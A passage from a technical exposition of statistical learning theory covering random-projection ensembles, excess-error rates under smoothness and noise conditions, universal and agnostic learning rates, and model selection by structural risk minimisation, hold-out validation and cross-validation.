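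Their second example is much less reliable. It applies neural networks with random weights and one hidden layer of four units to two of the three species in the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. They have only a lower bound on the ratio, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at a squared error of 0.11, from which they calculate that 4.6 × 10⁸ random networks would give a 90% chance of a hit. But their printed formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the settings they state. The formula also contains errors. The networks have sixteen first-layer weights, so the volume of a ball in weight space grows as the sixteenth power of its radius, but the formula uses the eighth. Correcting the powers lowers the bound to below 10⁻³⁰. The theorem behind it also requires a very wide network, and four units are too few. The figure of 4.6 × 10⁸ is therefore unsupported. This doesn't imply that good networks are rare,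 since a lower bound can be far too low and the two species are easy to tell apart.

### Voting instead of selecting

Keeping only the best direction discards all the others, most of which hold some information. In the ten-feature example, suppose instead that every random line votes for the class whose mean is nearer to x on that line. A line votes against the class with mean μ when x and μ project to opposite sides of the origin. This happens for a share ψ/π of the lines, where ψ is the angle between x and μ. The share is below 1/2 exactly when x lies on the same side of the Bayes boundary as μ, so with enough lines the majority vote is the Bayes classifier, even though half of the lines have a risk above 0.37 on their own.

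A vote doesn't need many lines. With B lines, its excess error is about 2.2/B, which is 0.02 for a hundred lines and 0.002 for a thousand. The best single line out of a thousand has an excess error of 0.032. If the class means have to be estimated from 200 examples, a vote of very many lines becomes the rule that assigns each object to the nearer estimated mean, which has an excess error of about 0.002.

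This works so well because the features are independent and have equal variances. In other problems the vote still converges to the nearest-mean rule, which may be far from optimal. If both classes have the same mean and differ only in shape, the rule is no better than guessing.

Cannings and Samworth combine voting with selection. Their ensemble divides many random projections into groups. For each projection, it maps the data into q dimensions, where q is small but need not be 1, and trains an ordinary classifier there. It then keeps the projection with the lowest estimated error in each group, and the classifiers trained on those projections vote. The default is 500 groups of 50, or 25,000 projections.

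The number of groups and the size of each group have different effects. Adding groups only makes the vote less random, and the only drawback is more computing time. Cannings and Samworth prove that the ensemble's expected error differs from that of an infinitely large ensemble by an amount proportional to one over the number of groups. Making each group larger means selecting from more projections, which can cause overfitting. Their bound on the excess error includes the term (1 − β)^G, where G is the group size and β is the probability that a random projection has an estimated error close to the lowest possible. This term is the probability that no projection in a group comes that close, and β is in effect a Rashomon ratio measured on the training data. Another term, for overfitting, grows with ln G. They remark that a longer search within a group may be futile, since a lower error estimate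 need not mean a lower error. In simulations, the choice of both numbers made little difference.

In the Gaussian example, the excess error depends heavily on how the projections are divided into groups. Suppose the true risk of every direction were known and 25,000 random lines were available. The best single line has a median excess error of about 0.014. A vote of 500 lines, each the best of 50, has a median below 0.001. A vote of all 25,000 lines has a median of about 0.0001, because this example doesn't need selection. With real training data, estimation error limits how low all three can go, and adding groups doesn't average it out because every group's projections are evaluated on the same examples.

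A majority vote can disagree with the Bayes classifier at a point x only if at least half the voters do, so the probability that it disagrees there is at most twice the average share of voters that disagree. Multiplying by |2η(x) − 1|, the excess error from disagreeing at x, and averaging over x shows that the vote's expected excess error is at most twice the average excess error of a single voter. Cannings and Samworth prove this for any threshold α, with 1/min(α, 1 − α) in place of two.

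They also advise against fixing the voting threshold at one half. If class 1 is more common than class 0, a projection that carries little information will predict class 1 almost everywhere, and a majority vote of such projections may assign every object to class 1. The ensemble therefore uses the training data to set the threshold. This takes little extra computation because the votes on the training examples are already available.

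In *Ultrahigh-dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis Using Random Projections*, Deb, Mukhopadhyay and Dutta (2025) drop the selection step and replace votes with scores. Quadratic discriminant analysis fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class and compares the two densities at x. Their method does this in each projected space and averages the log density ratios. It is intended for gene-expression data, such as a set of 72 leukaemia patients with 12,533 measurements each, where the usual covariance estimates cannot be inverted.

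One of their examples shows why scores may serve better than votes. Suppose that only one of d features differs between the classes, by √d, and that each projection is onto a single line that gives each feature a nonzero weight with probability 1/√d. With 12,533 features, about one projection in 112 includes the informative one. If the features are independent with variance 1, such a projection yields an average log density ratio of about 56 in favour of the right class, and the others yield about zero. One informative projection is then enough to decide the average. In a vote it would count no more than any of the 111 others, whose votes are nearly random, and the majority would become reliable only with well over ten thousand projections.

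Deb and colleagues prove that the error of their classifier goes to zero as the number of features grows, even if that number grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. Their assumptions make the classes easier to separate as features are added, so the Bayes risk also goes to zero. They do not show that the classifier's error approaches the Bayes risk when the classes overlap.

### The projected dimension as the complexity parameter

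When the projected space has more than one dimension, its dimension q also controls complexity. *Sharp Generalization Error Bounds for Randomly-Projected Classifiers* (Durrant and Kaban, 2013) studies a linear classifier trained by empirical risk minimisation after a single Gaussian random projection. Since n is 1, there is no selection among projections, and complexity depends on q. The projected family has VC dimension q + 1 instead of d + 1, so its uniform gap is narrower.

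The drawback is that projection can change an object's predicted label. The bounds depend on the probability of such a flip, which happens when projecting both the object and the boundary's weight vector puts the object on the other side of the boundary. For an object at an angle θ to the weight vector, with θ below 90 degrees, the flip probability is the share of a sphere in q + 1 dimensions covered by a cap of angular radius θ. At 60 degrees, it is 0.33 for q = 1, 0.13 for q = 5 and 0.009 for q = 20. Objects close to the boundary flip far more often, 35% of the time at 85 degrees with q = 20, but the two classes are often about equally likely there, so a flip adds little error.

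The ambient dimension d does not appear in the flip probability, so Durrant and Kaban need not assume that the classes are separable or that only a few features matter. But d still affects the angles between the objects and the weight vector. In a high-dimensional space, most objects are nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector unless the classes are well separated, and the bounds are useful only if the angles are favourable.

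For their ensemble, Cannings and Samworth want q to be as small as possible, because a smaller q improves the bounds, but large enough that some projection into q dimensions preserves the Bayes classifier. Their simulations suggest that choosing q too large is safer than choosing it too small. One simulation has 100 features, of which only the first two matter. Each class consists of two clouds of points at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the classes, and the Bayes risk is 4.5%. The table gives the test error of the ensemble with quadratic discriminant analysis.

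| Training examples | Ensemble, q = 2 | Ensemble, q = 5 | Quadratic discriminant analysis on all 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.2% | 39.3% | not computable |
| 200 | 29.4% | 22.3% | not computable |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 27.4% |

Five dimensions do better than two at every sample size, although two would be enough with the right projection. A random q-dimensional subspace contains, on average, q/d of the squared length of any given direction, which here is 2% for q = 2 and 5% for q = 5. Good projections are therefore more common when q is larger, and a group of 50 is more likely to contain one. In Deb and colleagues' theory, projecting also multiplies the measure of separation between the classes by q/d.

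The ensemble shares the weaknesses of its base classifier. With linear discriminant analysis, it had an error of at least 44% on this problem, whatever q was. In another simulation, with features so heavy-tailed that their variances are infinite, the ensemble with quadratic discriminant analysis still had an error of 42% even with 1,000 examples, while a random forest reached 19% and the ensemble with a nearest-neighbour rule reached 21%.

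Another way to choose q is to average the projections. Zhou and Cannings (2024) do this for regression in *Random-projection ensemble dimension reduction*. As before, they keep the best projection in each group, but they then combine the selected projections into one matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This ranks directions by how strongly the selected projections share them. To decide how many directions to keep, they compare the singular values with those from groups of one projection, where there is no selection and any shared direction is due to chance.

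Their illustration has 100 observations in 20 dimensions, and the response depends on a single direction. With 200 groups of 200 projections into five dimensions, the top-ranked direction came within about 5 degrees of the true one. Getting that close by keeping the best of many random lines would take about 3 × 10²⁰ lines.

The way the projections are drawn also matters. Zhou and Cannings found that Gaussian projections did worse than projections with heavy-tailed Cauchy entries when only a few features mattered, because a Cauchy projection tends to put most of its weight on a few features. They recommend drawing half of each kind. In Coupkova and Boutin's terms, a better way of drawing raises the Rashomon ratio, so fewer projections are needed for the same chance of finding a good one.

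## How small the excess error can be made

For random projections, the best balance between fit and gap depends on how common good directions are, which practitioners do not know. A grid is easier to analyse. Its complexity parameter is its cell width h. Let η(x) be the probability of class 1 at x. If η varies smoothly, simple powers of h bound both the approximation error and the estimation error.

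### The best cell width for a grid

Suppose the features lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A grid of width h cuts the cube into K = 1/h^d cells, and the classifier predicts the majority training label in each. Suppose also that η has smoothness β, with β between 0 and 1, meaning that its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most a constant times r^β. If β is 1, η has a bounded slope, and a smaller β allows more abrupt changes.

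Within a cell, η then differs from its average by at most a constant times h^β. Thresholding an approximation of η at 1/2 gives a classifier whose excess error is at most twice the approximation's average error, so the grid's approximation error is at most of order h^β.

*On public and private binary classification with metric space valued predictors* (Györfi, Kroll and Walk, 2026) gives a short proof that the estimation error is at most √(K/N). Let μ be the probability that an object falls in a given cell, and let ν be the probability that it falls there with label 1 minus the probability that it falls there with label 0. Giving the cell the wrong label adds |ν| to the risk. By Chebyshev's inequality, the majority label is wrong with probability at most μ/(Nν²). Since a probability is at most 1, it is also at most the square root of this bound, √μ/(√N |ν|). Multiplying by |ν| bounds the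 cell's expected contribution to the estimation error by √(μ/N), which does not depend on ν. Cells with a nearly even split often get the wrong label, but this adds little to the risk. The sum of these bounds over all K cells is largest when the cells are equally likely, and it is then √(K/N).

Adding the two errors gives

excess error ≤ A h^β + 1/√(N h^d)

where the constant A depends on η. Wider cells increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is lowest when the two are of the same order, which gives

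h of order N^(−1/(2β+d)), and excess error of order N^(−β/(2β+d))

Suppose that η changes by at most the largest change in any one feature, so that β and the slope are both 1. The bound is then 2h + 1/√(N h^d). With two features and 10,000 examples, it is lowest at h = 0.07, which gives about 200 cells with 50 examples each, and the bound is 0.28. With ten features and 10,000 examples, its lowest value is about 1.3. Two cells per feature already make 1,024 cells, which are far too wide to approximate η well. Lowering the bound to 0.28 with ten features would take about 870 billion examples.

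Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, cite Yuhong Yang's result that no method has a better worst-case rate over all η of smoothness β, though the bound may be loose for any particular problem. They also extend the definition to β above 1, where η must stay close to a polynomial around each point. A majority vote in a cell cannot use this extra smoothness, because it treats η as constant within the cell. Audibert and Tsybakov instead fit a small polynomial around each x, which attains the same rate formula for every β.

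### Noise conditions

Estimating η well everywhere is harder than classifying well, because small errors in the estimate matter only where η is close to 1/2. The rate above allows for the possibility that η is close to 1/2 for most objects. A noise condition, also called a margin condition, limits how often that happens:

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0

This is usually called the Tsybakov condition. It rules nothing out when α = 0, and a larger α means fewer ambiguous objects. Györfi and colleagues credit the discovery of how strongly the rate depends on η near the boundary to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, Tsybakov alone, and Audibert and Tsybakov.

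The student example from earlier has α = 1. The probability of passing crosses 1/2 at ten hours of study with a slope of 0.025 per hour, so the share of students within t of 1/2 is about 2t for small t. Any problem in which η crosses 1/2 at a steady slope and the features are not concentrated at the boundary also has α = 1. Pascal Massart's condition is stricter, because it requires η to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2 for all objects. Rosenberg's square, where η is either 0.1 or 0.9, satisfies it.

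The bound improves because a small estimation error limits both the share of objects affected and the error added on each. Suppose that an estimate of η is typically off by ε. The classifier can then differ from the Bayes classifier only where η is within about ε of 1/2, which by the noise condition is at most a share C ε^α of objects. This raises the probability of error on each of them by at most 2ε, so the excess error is of order ε^(1+α) instead of ε. If ε is 0.05 in the student example, about 10% of students are affected and the probability of error on each rises by at most 0.10, so the excess error is at most about 0.01. Without the condition the bound is 0.10.

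The estimate is sometimes off by much more than ε, so the proof has to cover that too. Audibert and Tsybakov sort the remaining objects into shells, each twice as far from 1/2 as the one before. From shell to shell the possible damage grows by a factor of 2^(1+α), but the probability of an error large enough to cause it falls much faster, like exp(−c 4^j) in shell j. The sum over all shells is therefore still of order ε^(1+α). The best estimates of η have an ε of order N^(−β/(2β+d)), which gives

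excess error of order N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

The width that attains this rate is still of order N^(−1/(2β+d)) for every α. The noise condition lowers the excess error at a given flexibility but does not change the best flexibility, so only β has to be estimated from the data.

| Features d | Rate, β = 1, no noise condition | Data needed to halve the error | Rate, β = 1 and α = 1 | Data needed to halve the error |
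|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | N^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 2 | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 5 | N^(−1/7) | 128 times | N^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| 10 | N^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | N^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 20 | N^(−1/22) | 4.2 million times | N^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

### What the fast rate assumes

The theorem assumes smoothness β, the noise condition with exponent α, and a feature density that is bounded above and has a positive lower limit wherever objects occur. The lower limit guarantees enough training examples near every x. Without it, the best rate is N^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)). With β = α = 1 and two features, that is N^(−2/5) instead of N^(−1/2). Under all three assumptions, no method has a better worst-case rate than the theorem's, as long as αβ is at most d.

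Smoothness and low noise are also hard to combine, because a smooth η can cross 1/2 only by passing through values near it. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that if α·min(β, 1) > 1, η cannot cross 1/2 anywhere inside the region where the features lie. Rates faster than 1/N, which require (α − 1)β > d, therefore occur only in unusual cases. Their paper prints this condition as αβ > d, which does not follow from its own formula. In their example, η is 1/2 at the centre of a ball and lower everywhere else, so the Bayes classifier predicts 0 for almost every object.

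Under Massart's condition, the excess error falls exponentially in N if η is smooth. Because η is then continuous, the condition requires a gap with no data between the two classes' regions, which is a strong assumption for real data.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, consider a family of VC dimension V and assume that |2η(x) − 1| is at least m for every object. This assumption lowers the worst-case estimation error only when m exceeds √(V/N). The hard example with 11 shattered points and 1,100 examples was at that limit, because its label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give m = 0.1, which equals √(11/1,100). For larger m, the worst-case error is of order V/(Nm), times a logarithm for some families.

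Fiedler (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, argues that smoothness may not capture how hard a classification problem is, and derives rates for support vector machines from a noise condition instead. A correct model with finitely many parameters does better still. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, give its excess error as a constant divided by N, plus smaller terms. The parameter estimates are off by about 1/√N, which shifts the boundary by a similar amount, and excess error grows with the square of the shift. Linear discriminant analysis behaved this way on the ten-feature Gaussian problem, where fifty times as many examples made its excess error about fifty times smaller.

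### Recent rates for partitions and nearest neighbours

Györfi and colleagues also drop the grid, because many kinds of data, such as texts or graphs, have distances but no coordinates to cut into cubes. They draw K unlabelled objects and form a cell around each one from the points closest to it. Under a noise condition and a smoothness condition suited to such spaces, they prove a rate of N^(−(1+α)/(d+2(1+α))) when the data behave as if they had d features. With two features and α = 1, the rate is N^(−1/3), which is slower than N^(−1/2) because the proof uses the noise condition only for the approximation error. They conjecture that the noise condition also reduces the estimation error, which would make the two rates equal.

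The second result covers the private setting, where each person adds random noise to their data before sending it, with a separate noisy entry for every cell. The noise in each cell's total contributes an error of order 1/√N, and there are K cells, so the estimation error rises from √(K/N) to K/√N. The best K is therefore smaller, and in the same example the rate slows to N^(−1/4).

Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026), in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, fill part of the space between Tsybakov's condition and Massart's. Their classifier predicts the majority label among the nearest training examples, and they assume that

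P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ a exp(−c t^(−b))

so objects become exponentially rare near the boundary without vanishing altogether. The excess error is then at most of order

exp(−C N^(b/(b+2+d/β)))

The exponent comes from balancing two probabilities. Estimating η to within ε requires neighbours within a distance of about ε^(1/β), a region that contains about N ε^(d/β) examples. A vote of that many neighbours is off by more than ε with probability about exp(−N ε^(2+d/β)), and the share of objects within ε of the boundary is about exp(−ε^(−b)). Choosing ε to make the two exponents equal gives the rate.

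With b = β = 1, the excess error is exp(−C N^(1/5)) for d = 2 and exp(−C N^(1/13)) for d = 10, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded features. For d = 10 and C = 1, the excess error is still 0.13 at 10,000 examples, so it can be large at realistic sample sizes even though it eventually falls faster than any inverse power of N. As b grows, the rate approaches the fully exponential one that holds under Massart's condition.

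### No rate holds for every distribution

All these rates depend on assumptions about η, and some assumption is unavoidable. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that for any method and any fixed N, the worst error over distributions with a Bayes risk of zero is at least 1/2. In the earlier example of equally likely objects with noise-free labels, increasing the number of objects from 2N to 100N raises the lower bound on the risk from 1/4 to 0.495.

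Yet some methods approach the Bayes risk on every distribution. Charles Stone proved this in 1977 for several methods, including nearest neighbours, where the number of neighbours has to grow with the sample size while its share of the sample goes to zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a fixed sample size, because Stone's concerns the limit as the sample grows. On the distribution with 100N objects, a sample of 1,000N includes almost all of them, so a sensible method makes hardly any mistakes. But with a sample of 1,000N, a distribution with 100,000N objects is as hard as the first one was with a sample of N.

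Devroye's other result is stronger, because it concerns a single distribution. For any method, any Bayes risk between 0 and 1/2, and any sequence a_N that goes to zero, however slowly, there is one distribution with that Bayes risk on which the method's excess error is above a_N for infinitely many N. This can happen when a distribution has a long tail of rare objects. For example, if the i-th object has a probability proportional to 1/(i ln² i) and the labels follow no pattern, the total probability of the unseen objects falls only like 1/ln N, and any method is wrong on them half the time on average. Going from a thousand examples to a million then only a little more than halves the error.

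### How the error falls on one fixed problem

Devroye and Lugosi point out that the bad distribution in worst-case bounds for families of finite VC dimension changes with N. Antos and Lugosi add that the bounds therefore don't show how the error falls on one fixed problem, where it might even fall exponentially.

Suppose that the labels contain no noise and that a method misclassifies only one rare object, which has probability p, and only until that object appears in the training data. Its expected error after N training examples is p(1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially in N for any fixed p. But at any given N the worst p is about 1/N, and the error there is about 0.37/N. A guarantee that covers every p at once therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/N, even though the error for each fixed p does.

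In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) classify the error rates that hold on every distribution when the constants may depend on the distribution. They assume noise-free labels that the family can fit. Apart from trivial families, the best method's error has only three possible rates: exponential, 1/N or arbitrarily slow.

Thresholds on a single feature illustrate the first two. If the feature takes only whole-number values, the rate is exponential. If it can be any real number, the rate is 1/N. A guessing game explains the difference. In each round a player names a value and hears its label, and the game continues as long as some threshold is consistent with all the labels. On the real line there is always another value between the last 0 and the last 1, so the player can keep both labels possible forever. On the whole numbers, the first label of 1 leaves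 finitely many thresholds, so the player can keep both labels possible for only finitely many more rounds. The general criterion for an exponential rate is that no such endless game exists, meaning that the family has no infinite Littlestone tree. Arbitrarily slow rates occur when the player can keep the game going while naming one value in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, with every combination of labels possible in every round.

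A family of classifiers with infinite VC dimension can still have an exponential universal rate. Suppose objects come in separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the family contains every classifier that labels the objects of one group in any way and everything else 0. Its VC dimension is infinite, so no uniform rate exists. The exponential universal rate is possible because a method can predict 0 everywhere until a 1 appears in the data, which identifies the group and leaves only finitely many possible labellings.

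*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extended the classification to noisy labels, measuring error relative to the best member of the family. The rate is exponential for finite families. For infinite families with no endless game, it is arbitrarily close to exponential but not exponential. If the simple game can go on for ever but the growing one cannot, the error eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√N, and no specific faster rate holds for all distributions. All other families have arbitrarily slow rates. Noise changes the rates, but the criteria are the same as without noise, except that finite families now form a separate case.

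### Empirical risk minimisation is not always optimal

Picking the classifier with the lowest training error, called empirical risk minimisation, can fall far short of these rates. In the family of groups, suppose that every true label is 0. Empirical risk minimisation may return a classifier that labels the unseen objects of some large group 1, since that classifier also has zero training error. If a few groups are enormous and not too improbable, this error can persist up to any chosen sample size, while the method that waits for its first 1 makes no mistakes. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for noise-free labels: exponential, 1/N, (ln N)/N and arbitrarily slow. With noise, Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found three, which do not include the near-exponential rate. Empirical risk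 minimisation therefore guarantees at most the "faster than 1/√N" rate for an infinite family that the best method learns at a near-exponential rate.

In the worst case the loss is smaller. Write τ for the risk of the best classifier in the family. Up to constants and a term for the confidence level, every method has an estimation error on some distribution of at least

√(τV/N) + V/N

while the bound for empirical risk minimisation is

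√(τV ln(1/τ)/N) + V ln(N/V)/N

When τ is a sizeable constant, the two agree. For small τ, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that the extra factor √ln(1/τ) is unavoidable for any method that must return a member of the family. Their proof uses about V/τ objects, a target that labels them all 1, and a family whose members each label exactly V of them 0. Such a method has to choose V objects to label 0, and the noisy sample is a poor guide to which choice does the least harm. The factor is 1.5 at τ = 0.1 and 2.1 at τ = 0.01, so it matters more to theory than to most applications.

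The better method of Hanneke and colleagues combines several classifiers from the family. It looks for two nearly optimal classifiers that disagree on many objects. If there are none, the good candidates are so alike that chance barely affects their comparison, and empirical risk minimisation is good enough. If there are two, exactly one of them errs wherever they disagree. Suppose each has a risk of 0.05 and they disagree on 4% of objects. Then both err on 3% of objects, and each has an error of only 0.031 among the objects on which they agree. The method repeats the search on the objects where the pair agrees, until the remaining problem is easy. It then trains one classifier for the objects on which all pairs agree and another for the rest, which are rare enough that a less accurate classifier does little harm.

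This left a surplus factor of ln⁵(N/V) in the V/N term. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed it and matched the lower bound at every τ, up to constants. Their method starts from a leave-one-out rule, which predicts one missing label from all the objects and all the other labels. Hiding a label leaves two possible labellings of the sample, and the rule decides in advance which one to predict for every such pair. It can do so in such a way that the number of mistakes, with each label hidden in turn, is at most

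M + 120 √(VM) + 7,202 V

where M is the fewest mistakes that any member of the family makes on the sample. The coefficient of 1 on M is the crucial part, because the earlier rule of this type, by Philip Long, had a larger one, which is too costly unless τ is close to zero. The method then averages rules trained on longer and longer initial stretches of the data and thresholds the result.

When labels are noise-free, simpler methods are enough to remove the factor ln(N/V). Hanneke and colleagues mention bagging, in which classifiers trained on resampled data vote, and a majority vote of three empirical risk minimisers.

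None of these results gives usable guarantees yet. The constant in Mathiasen and colleagues' theorem is 200 million. For affine classifiers on ten features, with τ = 0 and 95% confidence, their bound falls below 1/2 only after about seven billion examples.

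## Choosing the complexity from data

The best cell width for a grid depends on how smoothly η varies, and the best number of projections depends on how common good directions are, but practitioners don't know either of these. Training error alone can't be used to choose among nested families, because the most flexible family always fits the training data at least as well as the others. Structural risk minimisation adds a penalty for complexity to the training error, while hold-out validation and cross-validation measure the error on examples that were not used for training.

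### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation in the 1970s. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) present a general version in *Understanding Machine Learning*.

1. Before looking at the data, list the families F₁, F₂, … in order of growing flexibility, and give each a weight w(j), with the weights summing to at most 1.
2. For each family compute pen(j), a bound on its uniform gap that fails with probability at most w(j)δ.
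3. Find the classifier with the lowest training error in each family.
4. Among these, pick the one with the lowest sum R_train(f) + pen(j).

By the union bound, the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most δ. With M families, giving each a weight of 1/M treats them equally. An infinite list needs weights that shrink, such as 2^(−j) for the jth family.

Let f̂ be the classifier that the procedure picks, from family number ĵ, and let f_j be the member of F_j with the lowest risk. If no bound fails, then for every j

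R(f̂) ≤ R_train(f̂) + pen(ĵ) ≤ R_train(f_j) + pen(j) ≤ R(f_j) + 2 pen(j)

This is the earlier proof for a single family, except that the middle step now holds because f̂ has the lowest sum of training error and penalty. Since the chain holds for every j, it holds for the j with the smallest right-hand side. Subtracting the Bayes risk gives

R(f̂) − R* ≤ min over j of [approximation error of F_j + 2 pen(j)]

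Statisticians call this an oracle inequality. An oracle who knew every family's approximation error could pick the family with the lowest sum on the right-hand side, and the procedure achieves the same guarantee without knowing those errors. As before, a bound on the average over training sets includes the penalty only once, plus a small term for the chance that a bound fails.

Searching a list of families requires only slightly more examples than knowing the right family in advance. If F_j has VC dimension j, an error of ε requires on the order of (j + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that not knowing j adds only on the order of ln(2j)/ε² examples.

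### Sharing δ among the numbers of projections

To apply the procedure to random projections, draw the directions one after another without looking at the training data, and let the family for n consist of the thresholds on the first n directions. The families are then nested. Suppose the candidates for n are the powers of ten from 1 to a million. There are seven, so each gets a failure probability of δ/7, and the earlier 90% bound on the gap becomes

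pen(n) = √((8/N) ln(112nN/δ))

The table uses 10,000 examples, δ = 0.1 and the earlier problem with two Gaussian classes in ten dimensions.

| Projections n | Gap bound if n is fixed in advance | Penalty with δ shared | Excess error of the best direction | Excess + 2 × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.299 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.018 | 0.30 |
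| 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.32 |

The oracle inequality guarantees an excess error of at most about 0.30. If the best number of projections, 10,000, were known beforehand, the guarantee would be 0.29, so having to choose it from the data adds 0.01. Almost all of the remaining 0.29 comes from the looseness of the gap bound.

A short list of candidates gives a smaller penalty than a long one. If every whole number were a candidate, with weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the penalty at 10,000 projections would rise from 0.143 to 0.183. Skipping the values in between loses little, because the risk of the best direction changes slowly with n.

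A penalty that is far too large as a guarantee can still lead to a sensible choice, because only the differences between penalties matter in step 4. Adding the same constant to every penalty therefore has no effect on the choice. Multiplying them all by a constant can change it, and the theory leaves the right constant uncertain.

### Hold-out validation

Hold-out validation measures error on examples not used for training, instead of using a penalty for complexity. It sets aside m of the N examples at random, trains one classifier for each candidate complexity on the rest, and picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the m held-out examples.

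The held-out examples played no part in the training, so from their point of view the M trained classifiers are fixed. The earlier bound for a finite family, from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, therefore covers them, with m in place of N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's held-out error is within ε of its risk, where

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2m))

For 20 candidates, 2,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039. The chosen classifier's risk is then at most 0.077 above that of the best candidate, by the same argument that bounds estimation error by twice the uniform gap.

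The bound on the uniform gap for 20,000 random projections was about 0.9 with 200 examples. Part of the difference is due to sample size, but with 2,000 examples the projection bound is still 0.30, nearly eight times the hold-out figure. There are two reasons:

- Validation compares 20 classifiers, whereas the projection bound has to cover up to 160 million labellings.
- The ghost-sample argument leaves an exponent of ε²N/8, and Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no ghost sample here, has 2ε²m.

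Validation also works for any learning method, including methods whose growth function nobody can calculate. It estimates the error on the actual distribution, while the penalties above allow for the worst possible distribution. For these reasons it is usually the better choice in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it the more practical approach, because the bound behind structural risk minimisation is often pessimistic.

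The drawback is that the classifiers learn from fewer examples. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, bounded the effect of this by comparing hold-out with other selection rules. Suppose hold-out sets aside a share γ of the N examples, and the other rule chooses among the same trained candidates, never picking a complexity above some fixed power of the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the hold-out choice is at most the risk the other rule would reach with (1 − γ)N examples, plus a term of the order of √(ln(N/δ)/(γN)). This follows because no rule can do better than the best candidate trained on those (1 − γ)N examples, and the hold-out choice's risk exceeds that candidate's by at most the second term.

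Training on less data usually raises the error only slightly. If the excess error falls like 1/√N, withholding 10% of the data raises it by about 5%. The increase can be much larger when the error drops suddenly at some sample size. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of 950 particular bits are 1. A thousand noise-free random examples almost certainly determine which bits matter, but 900 leave at least 2^50 candidate sets of bits, and every wrong set gives the wrong label half the time. Withholding 100 of 1,000 examples therefore almost certainly raises the error from 0 to 1/2. A smaller γ makes such a failure less likely but increases the second term. Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analyses the split in terms of how fast approximation and estimation error fall.

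Validation can overfit too, if it compares enough candidates. With 2,000 held-out examples, going from 20 candidates to a million raises ε from 0.039 to 0.065, provided nobody picks new candidates after seeing the held-out errors. The selected candidate's held-out error also slightly underestimates its risk on average, so practitioners usually keep a third set of examples to estimate that risk.

Plotting training and validation error against complexity helps to check whether the candidates are well chosen. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example of fitting a polynomial, degree 3 is best, and a search over degrees 1, 10 and 20 alone would miss it. If the result is poor and the family's lowest training error is high, the family's lowest risk is probably high too. A richer family or better features may then help, unless the Bayes risk itself is high.

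If the training error is low and the validation error is high, a learning curve is more informative. It shows the validation error after training on the first 10% of the examples, then on 20%, and so on. If the error falls as examples are added, more data would help. If it stays near 1/2, the curve gives no evidence that the family contains a good classifier.

### Cross-validation

When data are scarce, setting some aside for a single comparison is wasteful. Cross-validation uses every example for both purposes. With ten folds it works like this:

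1. Split the examples at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. For each candidate complexity, train on nine folds and measure the error on the tenth. Repeat this until each fold has been the tenth once.
3. Average the ten error rates and pick the complexity with the lowest average.
4. Train again at that complexity on all N examples.

With N folds of one example each, the method has the name leave-one-out.

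Cross-validation often works very well, but its theory is less complete than that for a single hold-out set. The hold-out proof needs test examples that are independent of the classifiers. In ten-fold cross-validation, each example that tests one classifier helps to train the other nine, so the ten error rates depend on one another. Kearns and colleagues expected this to do little harm on many problems, but they could not prove their results for cross-validation and analysed a single split instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a rigorous understanding of cross-validation an open problem. They cite positive results for local rules, such as nearest neighbours, and for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when one training example changes.

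One of their exercises shows how leave-one-out can fail without stability. The labels are fair coin flips, and the method predicts 1 for every object if the training set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Its risk is always 1/2. If the full sample has an odd number of 1s, removing an example labelled 1 leaves an even number, so the method wrongly predicts 0. Removing an example labelled 0 leaves an odd number, so the method wrongly predicts 1. The estimated error is therefore 1. If the full sample has an even number of 1s, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 0. Leave-one-out is off by 1/2 on every sample because removing a single example can reverse the prediction for every object.

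### Learning intervals from noisy labels

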